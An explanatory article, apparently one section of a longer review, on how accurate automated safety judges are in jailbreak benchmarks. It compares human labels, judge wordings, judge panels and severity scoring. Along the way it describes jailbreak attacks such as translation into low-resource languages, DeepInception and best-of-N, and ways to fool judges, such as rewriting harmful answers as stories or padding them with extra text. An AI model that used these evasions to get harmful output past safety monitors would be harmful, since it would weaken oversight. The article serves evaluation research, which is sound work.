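The two Qwen judges were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed most of the harmful ones, so a model tested with them would have looked very safe. Multiplying the classifier's ASR by its precision lowers it from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%, but the same correction lowers Phi's from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate.

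Phrase matching may do no worse than these small models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested a refusal-phrase judge on HarmBench's human-labelled responses, of which 45% were again harmful. The judge's F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 0.74, compared with 0.72 for Phi, the best of Gao's three language models.

Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions and ran all four in a compressed form, so the results don't apply to language-model judges in general. Llama 3 70B, for instance, caught 94.5% of the harmful responses in Chao and colleagues' comparison. The classifier also had an advantage because Mazeika and colleagues had used this validation set to develop it. They tuned GPT-4's instructions to match the set's human labels, then trained the classifier on GPT-4's verdicts. On Wan and colleagues' responses, the same classifier caught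 only 27 of the 48 harmful ones (56%).

### The same content in another style

A judge's error rates can change with the style of a response even if the content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 of the labelled JailbreakBench responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the originals at least 99% of the time. Bullet points made little difference to the judges, but stories made a large one:

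| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, as stories | ASR, original | ASR, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 54% | 58% |

The two ASR columns follow from the published error rates, with a true rate of 50% throughout. For the HarmBench classifier, the share of missed harm rose by 0.24, or 12 of the 50 harmful responses, and the ASR fell by 16 percentage points. A target model that tends to answer in narrative form, or any model under an attack that asks for fiction, could look safer for this reason alone. An attacker can also fool a judge by adding text to a response while leaving its harmful content intact.

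### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges perform only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. Its evidence is 6,642 human labels, many more than earlier checks used.

The study used 100 HarmBench requests, five attacks and four target models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B). The attacks were sending the plain request repeatedly, GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, and best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of a request and samples up to 10,000 responses. People rated the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the response would not work.

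Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, balanced between harmful and harmless for each pair of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

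Changing the score at which a judge flags a response would not have solved the problem. Schwinn and colleagues measured how well judges separate harmful from harmless responses using the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining the judges did not help much either, because on some requests almost all of them were wrong.

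These errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision.

#### A sample of hard cases

Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT's evaluator, had already flagged. They did this because most responses to attacks are obvious refusals, and labelling those would have used up the budget. The accuracy figures therefore describe how the judges did on a difficult subset, not on a whole test.

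The labelled set contains 1,437 harmful items and 5,205 harmless ones, so more than three-quarters of the StrongREJECT judge's flags in this sample were false alarms. The paper describes the set as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages are swapped.

The selection explains much of the difference between these results and the high agreement in earlier studies. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals and 200 are hard to judge. A judge that is right on 99% of the first group and 55% of the second is right on 792 + 110 = 902 responses, or 90%. Wan and colleagues' data follow a similar pattern. All eight of their judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting ten, so every disagreement was among the remaining 112.

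The same judges agree closely with human labels in some studies and less closely in others. Mazeika and colleagues reported 93.2% agreement with people for the HarmBench classifier, on a validation set that they had balanced using the classifier's own verdicts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found 94.8% agreement for Llama Guard 3 on 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false alarms. The way responses were selected may not explain the whole difference in agreement, because the studies also used different attacks, target models and labelling rules.

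Calling judges in general a "coin flip" is therefore too strong. But the hard cases matter disproportionately, because an ASR counts only the responses the judge flags. A judge can agree with people on 90% of all responses and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports.

The study also can't show how many harmful responses the StrongREJECT judge missed, since nobody labelled the responses it had passed as safe. The corrected ASRs could be well below the true rates because the correction only removes false alarms.

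#### Does best-of-N really fall?

Multiplying by precision overcorrects when an attack makes many attempts, because a goal may have several flagged responses and only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flags is right. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

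Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, corrected for this and got a milder result. Two people checked 400 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for single greedy responses and 54% for goals on which it had flagged only one of many samples. After the correction, AutoDAN's attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 71% to 57% with one attempt, but only from 96% to 95% with 50 attempts. The drop to 57% doesn't match the stated precision, since 59% of 71% is 42%. Using 42% would make the advantage of repeated sampling even larger.

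The correction for 50 attempts depends on the judge's errors being fairly independent. If a judge repeatedly flags the same kind of harmless answer to one request, ten flags are hardly better evidence than one. Someone would have to read several flagged responses to each request to find out whether this happens.

#### Easier and harder test sets

Schwinn and colleagues also released two datasets. One, ReliableBench, contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, and their average accuracy rises to 70% on these requests. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes the mix of harms, so an ASR on ReliableBench isn't comparable with one on the full set.

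JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new judges, contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. To check that these responses are hard for judges in general, Schwinn and colleagues repeatedly left out one judge and selected responses using the other three. On responses that exactly one of the three had labelled correctly, the omitted judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time.

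### False alarms over many attempts

A low false positive rate can still ruin a score that counts a goal as broken after a single flag. False alarms add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags each response with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that a goal looks broken within K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K:

| Attempts per goal | f = 0.05% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
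|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a judge has a false positive rate of 1%, a perfectly safe model would have an expected ASR@100 of 63%. Even the best judges in Chao and colleagues' comparison had false positive rates of about 10%. The test set included many harmless responses chosen to look harmful, though, so plain refusals should cause far fewer false positives.

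As with real successes, the formula gives too high a figure when the false positive rate differs between goals. If a judge wrongly flags half of the responses to 2% of the goals and none of the others, its average false positive rate is 1%, but only 2% of the goals ever look broken. An evaluator can't tell from the average rate alone whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few goals.

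With 100 attempts per goal, keeping false alarms to 5% of goals requires an f of about one in 2,000. To establish that f is this low, people would have to check roughly 6,000 harmless responses and find no false flags. Having someone read the flagged responses takes far less labelling. With 100 goals and up to five flagged responses for each, it requires at most 500 labels and directly confirms many of the real successes.

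### How far people agree

Human labelers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. The three experts in Chao and colleagues' study agreed about 95% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues bought 4,272 of their labels from an outside service, checked 90 of them and agreed with 95% of those. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear only 95% accurate.

Other studies found less agreement. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

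**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If both experts had labelled half of the responses as harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.69 would mean they agreed on about 85% of the responses.

Some apparent errors by a judge may be errors by the labeller. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a person and an automated judge agreed on 74% of responses in a first check, and on 80% in a second check after the person had been trained on the judge's scoring rules.

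Labellers also need the right knowledge and a clear rule for what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. They counted weapon-making steps as harmful even if the steps would fail, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Schwinn and colleagues counted any attempt to comply as harmful, so they could label an absurd fake news story harmful when Wan and colleagues would not. One person produced all 1,040 of Wan and colleagues' labels, so we can't tell how far others would have agreed.

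An evaluator should give labellers the success criteria that the score is supposed to measure. At least two people should label each response without knowing which model or attack produced it, and the sample should include responses that the judge marked as safe.

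## Changing the judge or its instructions

An evaluator without human labels can still find out how much a score depends on the judge. The evaluator can save the target models' responses, have them labeled again using a different judge model, reworded instructions, or both, and compare the two sets of scores. The responses stay the same, so any difference comes from the judging.

### How closely two judges agree

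Suppose two judges label the same 100 responses:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A passes | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 30% with judge A and 20% with judge B. The judges disagree on 20 responses, but the ASR differs by only ten percentage points because the disagreements partly cancel out. The share of responses they disagree on is therefore an upper limit on the change in ASR. Two judges can give the same ASR while disagreeing on many responses.

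The judges agree on the other 80%, but they would agree on many responses even if their labels were unrelated. If they flag shares a and b of the responses, the agreement expected by chance is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 62% here. Cohen's kappa, used earlier to compare human labellers, corrects for chance agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. The correction matters most when judges flag few responses. If each judge flagged five of the 100 responses and they never flagged the same one, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be −0.05. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this correction to more than two judges.

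A low kappa doesn't show which judge is wrong. The judges may follow different definitions of success, as HarmBench and StrongREJECT do, and each may apply its own correctly. Or they may share a definition that one or both misapply. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, argues that such disagreement shows that a benchmark is under-specified, not inaccurate. The benchmark's description leaves open a choice that changes the score, and only a comparison with human labels can show which choice is better.

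### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Zhang collected responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 text prompts, then had Claude Sonnet 4-6 judge all of them 12 times with differently worded instructions. The instructions always defined a response as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in the request.

Six of the wordings told the judge to split each response into claims and assess them one by one, and six asked for a single overall assessment. Within each group, half described the judge as an experienced safety expert and half gave it no persona. This made four kinds of instructions, with three wordings of each. The harmful-response rates varied widely:

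| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

DeepSeek's rate nearly tripled, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Most of the variation came from rewording instructions of the same kind. DeepSeek's rate was 20.3% with one wording without a persona, which began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% with another, which began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The deliberate changes had smaller effects on average. Asking for an overall assessment instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the average rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and removing the persona raised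 it from 11.4% to 12.9%.

The third wording of each kind gave the highest rate for every model except MiniMax. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter. These phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the third wordings without a persona raised the rates too.

A judge's verdicts should change when the policy changes and stay the same when only its wording changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the policy should have changed no verdicts, but it changed 6% to 9%.

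#### Which models changed places

The ranking of the six models was more stable than their scores. Zhang compared the rankings from every pair of wordings and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives a tau of 13/15, or 0.87. The rankings from two wordings therefore typically differed by about one swap.

GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 were the least stable pair. With two wordings that used the same persona, their order reversed:

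| Instructions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess each claim | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Make one overall assessment | 15.0% | 16.8% |

Sonnet looked safer than GLM-5 under nine of the 12 wordings, GLM-5 looked safer under two, and they tied under one. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every wording and MiniMax the lowest, though MiniMax tied once with GPT-4.1.

Zhang also resampled the 400 prompts 1,000 times to see whether the order would hold for a slightly different prompt set. In 84% of the resamples, GLM-5 and Sonnet changed places between at least two of the wordings. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax did so in 52%. MiniMax's first place is therefore less secure than Zhang suggests by calling both ends of the ranking stable. DeepSeek's last place changed in at most 1% of the resamples.

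#### Why copyright requests moved most

The results also depended heavily on the kind of request. For copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the prompts, the harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 percentage points across the wordings. The next largest differences were 5.4 points for misinformation and 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons. The rate for harassment did not vary, because the judge flagged no responses in that category.

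These figures imply that the average rate on the other 300 prompts moved by no more than about 3.5 points. This limit is approximate because the category averages imply an overall rate of about 9%, while the main results give 12%. But an evaluator who leaves out copyright should expect a much smaller effect from rewording.

Zhang thinks the copyright responses were ambiguous, for example when a model paraphrased a protected text. The definition of harm may have added to the problem because it is based on whether a response contains actionable information. That criterion makes sense for a bomb recipe but is hard to apply to song lyrics, where the text itself is the violation.

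#### The judge model and the limits of the experiment

In a second analysis, Zhang gave some of the wordings to MiniMax M2 and others to GLM-5. GLM-5 reported the highest average rate, 14.2%, which might suggest that it is a strict judge. But it received only the third wordings, which had also produced the highest rates with Sonnet. Comparing the judges on the same wordings gives a different picture:

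| Wordings | Rate with Sonnet | Rate with the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| First and second, overall assessment | 11.6% | 8.6% (MiniMax M2) |
| Third, all four kinds | 17.0% | 14.2% (GLM-5) |

Sonnet was about three points stricter than either of the others. With Sonnet alone as the judge, the average rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% across the 12 wordings. In this experiment, the wording mattered more than the choice of judge model, at least on average.

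The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether 13% or 37% is more accurate for DeepSeek. Each target model answered each prompt only once, at temperature 0, and a new set of responses might have changed the order of models with similar scores. Sonnet was both the main judge and one of the targets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this a conflict of interest, because language models may favour responses that resemble their own. Without human labels, we can't tell whether Sonnet judged its own responses too leniently.

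### An attack that went from first to last

Zhang's wordings all shared one definition of harm. Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges with different criteria: the list of refusal phrases, the classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's scoring rubric. They ran each of eight attacks with 50 requests on three models, so each percentage below is a share of 150 cases.

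| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

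Translation was the most successful attack according to the phrase list and the classifier, but the least successful according to the rubric judge. Kendall's tau is 0.64 between the phrase list's ranking and the classifier's, but −0.46 between either of these and the rubric judge's. The rubric judge therefore ranks most pairs of attacks in the opposite order from the other two judges.

The translation attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the responses back into English. The manual check of Vicuna's responses showed that the model often treated the task as a translation exercise. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a sentence describing such a letter. This sentence contains no refusal phrase, and the classifier also often gave such responses a high risk score. The rubric scores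 how specific and convincing an answer is, so a restated request should score close to zero.

DeepInception hides a request inside layers of science fiction. The rubric judge counted 56 of its 150 cases as successes and the classifier counted none, so the rubric judge was not simply stricter than the classifier. The classifier may have missed harmful content in stories, as the HarmBench classifier did when Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as fiction. The rubric judge may also have given too much credit to detailed but harmless stories. Nguyen and colleagues did not label the responses by hand, so they could not tell which judge was right.

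The comparison also changed how multiple responses to a request were handled. Four attacks, including translation, produced several candidate responses for each request. The phrase list counted a success if any candidate lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier evaluated only one candidate, chosen by a separate scoring model. The rubric judge scored all the candidates and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest score makes success more likely, so it can't explain why translation scored only 2.7%.

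Persuasion's first place under the rubric judge is somewhat suspect because Qwen3 30B both wrote the persuasive versions of the requests and judged the responses. A different judge model with the same rubric would show whether using the same model for both helped persuasion rank first.

The three target models ranked in the same order under every judge, unlike the attacks. Vicuna had the highest average ASR and Llama 2 the lowest. But Llama 2's average fell from 45% with the phrase list to 10% with the rubric judge, so a single figure for that model would mean little without the judge's name.

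### Where judges disagree most

Judges agree more about responses to openly violent or criminal requests than about advice that could be risky. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models yes-or-no questions about the same responses, all written by GPT-4o mini, such as whether each was safe, helpful or a refusal. Of the English requests, 300 asked for decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 involved violence, self-harm, crime or similar subjects.

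| Question, English responses | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

For advice, the judges agreed on safety 74% of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero. Most of the disagreement seems to come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not advise people in regulated fields. The other judges rated most of it safe.

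A simplified case shows how one judge can have this effect. Suppose five judges call every response safe and the sixth calls every response unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, so raw agreement is 67%. But five-sixths of the labels are "safe", and random labels in that proportion would agree 72% of the time. Alpha is therefore (0.67 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about −0.2.

Haiku was not necessarily wrong, because the question did not specify whether unlicensed financial advice counts as unsafe and each judge had to decide. Other disagreements are harder to defend. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, although the English version had no warning either.

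#### Same model, different instructions

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 responses from 16 models. Agreement between the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.23 overall and 0.10 for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

The lowest kappa reported for a pair of judges is 0.03, between StrongREJECT's rubric and a general safety prompt, both run on Claude Haiku 4.5. The highest is 0.67, between the instructions from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, run on models from different companies. Judges that run on different models can therefore agree more than judges that share one.

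Some of the prompts were harmless, which probably lowered the agreement. StrongREJECT's rubric gives a high score to any specific and convincing answer, even if the request was innocent, while a judge that checks for dangerous content would pass the same answer. The rubric assumes that every prompt is harmful, so its scores are misleading on a set that also includes harmless ones.

#### Default judges in a security scanner

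Companies often test models with automated scanners, which have built-in attacks and judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 attack categories in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of Garak's default judges are rules that look for particular words or patterns. Erez and colleagues ran the attacks on three models and had Grok 4.1 judge the same responses as the default judges.

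In 22 of the 25 categories, Grok and the default judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses, and in six they disagreed on more than half. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

To find out whether the default judges or Grok were more accurate, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee. In the 22 categories, the default judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The referee is itself a language model, but a person who labelled 200 of the responses agreed with it on 93% of them.

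In the Misleading category, the default judge matched the referee only 2% of the time. Reversing its labels would have raised that to 98%, so the rule and the referee probably used opposite criteria. The default rules did better than Grok in four categories, including one that tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, so replacing every rule with a language model would make some results worse.

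Erez and colleagues also report that the judge could change a category's ASR by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They based this range on the share of responses that Grok and the referee labelled differently. It is a worst case, reached only if all the disagreements go the same way.

### When changing the judge matters little

In the robot-safety tests in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), replacing GPT-5 as the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed no model's score by more than 1.5 percentage points. Only three models changed rank, and their scores were within 1.9 points of one another. All the judges had reference answers and fixed criteria for each part of the response, which left less to interpretation. The judges did not consistently favour their own companies' models. For example, the Claude judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 a slightly lower score than GPT-5 did.

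A comparison within one study can also hold when a change of judge changes the ASRs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a guardrail, a filter meant to block harmful responses, under two conditions. Four judges scored the same saved responses and gave different ASRs, but with every judge the ASR moved in the same direction between the two conditions. An evaluator can therefore trust a before-and-after comparison made with one judge more than a comparison of ASRs from papers that used different judges.

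### Panels of judges

One response to unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 94.2% with five. Voting helps here because the other judges usually outvote one that makes a mistake.

Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share. Language models learn from similar data, and the same responses tend to mislead them. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent information as

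**n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

judges. With ρ at 0.4, three judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones and nine are worth about 2.1. Adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, or 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine judge models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that had each been labeled by 100 people. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

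Using judge models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested panels of judges on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The judges chose the better response in each pair, rather than labelling a single response as harmful.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
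|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models did slightly worse as a panel than individually on average. This can happen when two judges often make the same mistake and outvote the third. The mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate, probably because small and large models made different mistakes. On a second dataset, the three leading models beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%, so panels whose judges are more independent don't always vote more accurately.

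The results on safety labels are also mixed. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models matched that of three people on 92.2% of 500 samples. In Erez and colleagues' scanner test, a panel of three judges matched the referee on 88.1% of responses. Grok alone matched it on 89.3%, and the other two judges on 85.3% and 82.0%. A panel can therefore protect an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best from relying on a weaker one. An evaluator with enough human labels to identify the best judge may do just as well using it alone.

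Agreement among judges on a panel is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them, and on some of the requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nearly unanimous judges consistently contradicted the human labels. Keeping only the responses on which judges agree doesn't solve the problem. Jeon and colleagues raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.23 to about 0.8 by dropping the contested 45% of their data, but because they selected the remaining responses for agreement, the higher kappa doesn't show that the judges were more accurate.

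A panel can also have high error rates in actual use. The one chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It had the best balance of errors among the panels tested, and its designers had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer hazardous responses. At those rates, the panel would flag 38% of the responses from a model that never gave a hazardous one. The benchmark therefore grades models against a reference system scored by the same panel, which removes some of the shared error but can't remove errors that affect one model more than another.

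Voting is least useful when the judges follow different definitions. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test, the other five judges would usually have outvoted Haiku on financial advice, producing a low harmful-response rate that hid the disagreement. Haiku's answer would have been right for a bank that forbids its chatbot to give such advice. The bank would need to write that rule into every judge's instructions before counting votes.

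## Grading how serious a failure is

A judge that can only answer yes or no loses information even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose a target model writes a convincing email for a fake charity and also gives a nerve agent recipe that names the wrong chemicals. A judge that checks only for compliance labels both responses 1, even though the email is ready to send and the recipe doesn't work. A working nerve agent would do far more damage than the email, but very few people could make one.

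The yes-or-no label combines whether the model complied, whether someone could use the answer, how much damage it would do, and how likely someone is to carry it out. Some benchmarks separate two of these. *SafeRBench* (2025), for example, has its judge give each response one grade from 0 to 3 for risk and another for how feasible the content is in practice. The risk grade depends partly on whether the response includes disclaimers, although a warning doesn't make a working recipe less dangerous.

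### How useful the answer is

StrongREJECT's judge first decides whether the model refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is. Nguyen and colleagues write the score as

**score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8**

The two ratings add up to between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. Without the subtraction, an answer with the lowest possible ratings would still score higher than a refusal.

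Suppose a model answers two requests. The judge rates the first answer 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, and the second 3 for both. The first answer scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625 and the second scores (3 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so the first answer succeeds and the second fails, though they differ by only one point on one rating. The cut-off also treats the first answer the same as a perfect one and the second the same as a refusal.

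A cut-off can reverse the ranking of two models. If one model scores 0.5 on all 100 goals, its average score is 0.5 but its ASR is 0%. If another scores 1 on 20 goals and refuses the other 80, its average is only 0.2 but its ASR is 20%. The average also hides information, since 0.2 could mean 20 answers that score 1 and 80 refusals, or 100 answers that each score 0.2.

Souly and colleagues chose the two ratings by trying ten on a small set of prompts and keeping those that best predicted their own scores. They weighted the two equally because the best-fitting weights depended too much on the particular prompts and attacks. The resulting evaluator is much better at recognising useless answers than at grading useful ones. Its average error was 0.077 on 1,361 responses that people had also rated, but 0.196, about a fifth of the scale, on responses they had rated above zero. HarmBench's classifier,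 which only answers yes or no, did slightly worse on those responses, with an error of 0.239.

StrongREJECT does not measure severity, because its formula doesn't include the subject of the request. A full answer about counterfeiting and a full answer about terrorism both score 1. Souly and colleagues also avoided the most serious topics and chose requests that a non-expert with internet access could answer within an hour. These choices make the responses safer to publish, but the benchmark can't show how a model handles requests for rare and dangerous expertise. *HarmProfile* (2026) nevertheless uses StrongREJECT in its harmfulness scores.

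### Scoring an answer part by part

A judge that gives one rating to a whole answer may reward it for looking like a set of instructions. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, try to prevent this by having GPT-4o split each request into at most five sub-questions and give each a weight. Their system removes irrelevant sentences from the response and matches the rest to the sub-questions. A judge then scores each part as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the total is

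**score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ**

where sᵢ is the score for part i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a request about making a bomb, the weights were 0.35 for materials, 0.45 for assembly and 0.20 for detonation. One response listed baking ingredients, gave vague assembly steps and left out detonation. It scored 0.25 for assembly and nothing for the other parts, so its total was 0.45 × 0.25, or 0.1125. Chu and colleagues count 0.25 or less as a failure, 0.75 or more as a full success, and anything between as a partial success.

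To check the method, three people labelled 400 responses using the same three levels. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82). JADES matched the majority label on 98.5% of responses when partial successes counted as successes, but on only 86.3% when all three levels had to match. Most of the difference came from 48 responses that people labelled as full successes and JADES labelled as partial. These were 41% of all the full successes.

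Chu and colleagues then re-examined published attacks. JailbreakBench's judge had given one of them, LAA, an ASR of 93% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. With JADES, the ASR was 69% counting partial successes and 14% counting only full ones. The 14% is probably too low, because JADES missed some full successes among the 400 labelled responses. If it missed them as often here, the true figure would be about 23%.

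The cut-off also affects which model looks safer. LAA's attack success rate on GPT-4 was 72% counting partial answers and 10% counting only full successes. GPT-4 therefore did slightly worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo if partial answers count and slightly better if they don't, though with 100 requests either difference could be due to chance.

The method depends on a judge model that rarely refuses. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for every step except splitting the requests, the results agreed poorly because GPT-4.1 often refused. The judge can also miss factual errors in an answer that otherwise looks complete. On a separate set of 200 responses, adding a step that checked facts against Wikipedia raised accuracy from 85% to 97%.

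In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave less to the judge's discretion by writing the scoring points in advance. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who devised Generation Exploitation.) They reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that the lack of criteria for individual requests had produced misleading results. For each of 200 questions, they listed what a useful answer would have to name and which steps it would have to explain, with an average of 4.3 points per question. The score is the share of these points that a judge finds in the response.

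The most effective attack, AutoDAN, averaged 29%, although earlier studies had reported attack success rates above 90% for some methods. The figures are not directly comparable because the 29% is an average share of scoring points, not a share of requests fulfilled, and AutoDAN ran on only two of the five models.

Three judge models scored answers more consistently when they were given written scoring points. The variance between their scores was 82% to 83% lower than with the instructions from HarmBench, PAIR or StrongREJECT. Part of this drop may reflect lower scores, since judges that all give zero agree perfectly. Two experts labelled 700 cases and agreed with each other on 93.4%. The main judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with one on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. This suggests that the judge can find the listed points, but it can't show that the list is complete, and an answer that described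 a workable method missing from the list could score zero.

The weights in JADES reflect how much each part of an answer helps the attacker, not how much damage the whole answer could do. Huang and colleagues considered weighting their scoring points by severity, but decided this would be too subjective and counted them equally.

### When three failures are worse than eight

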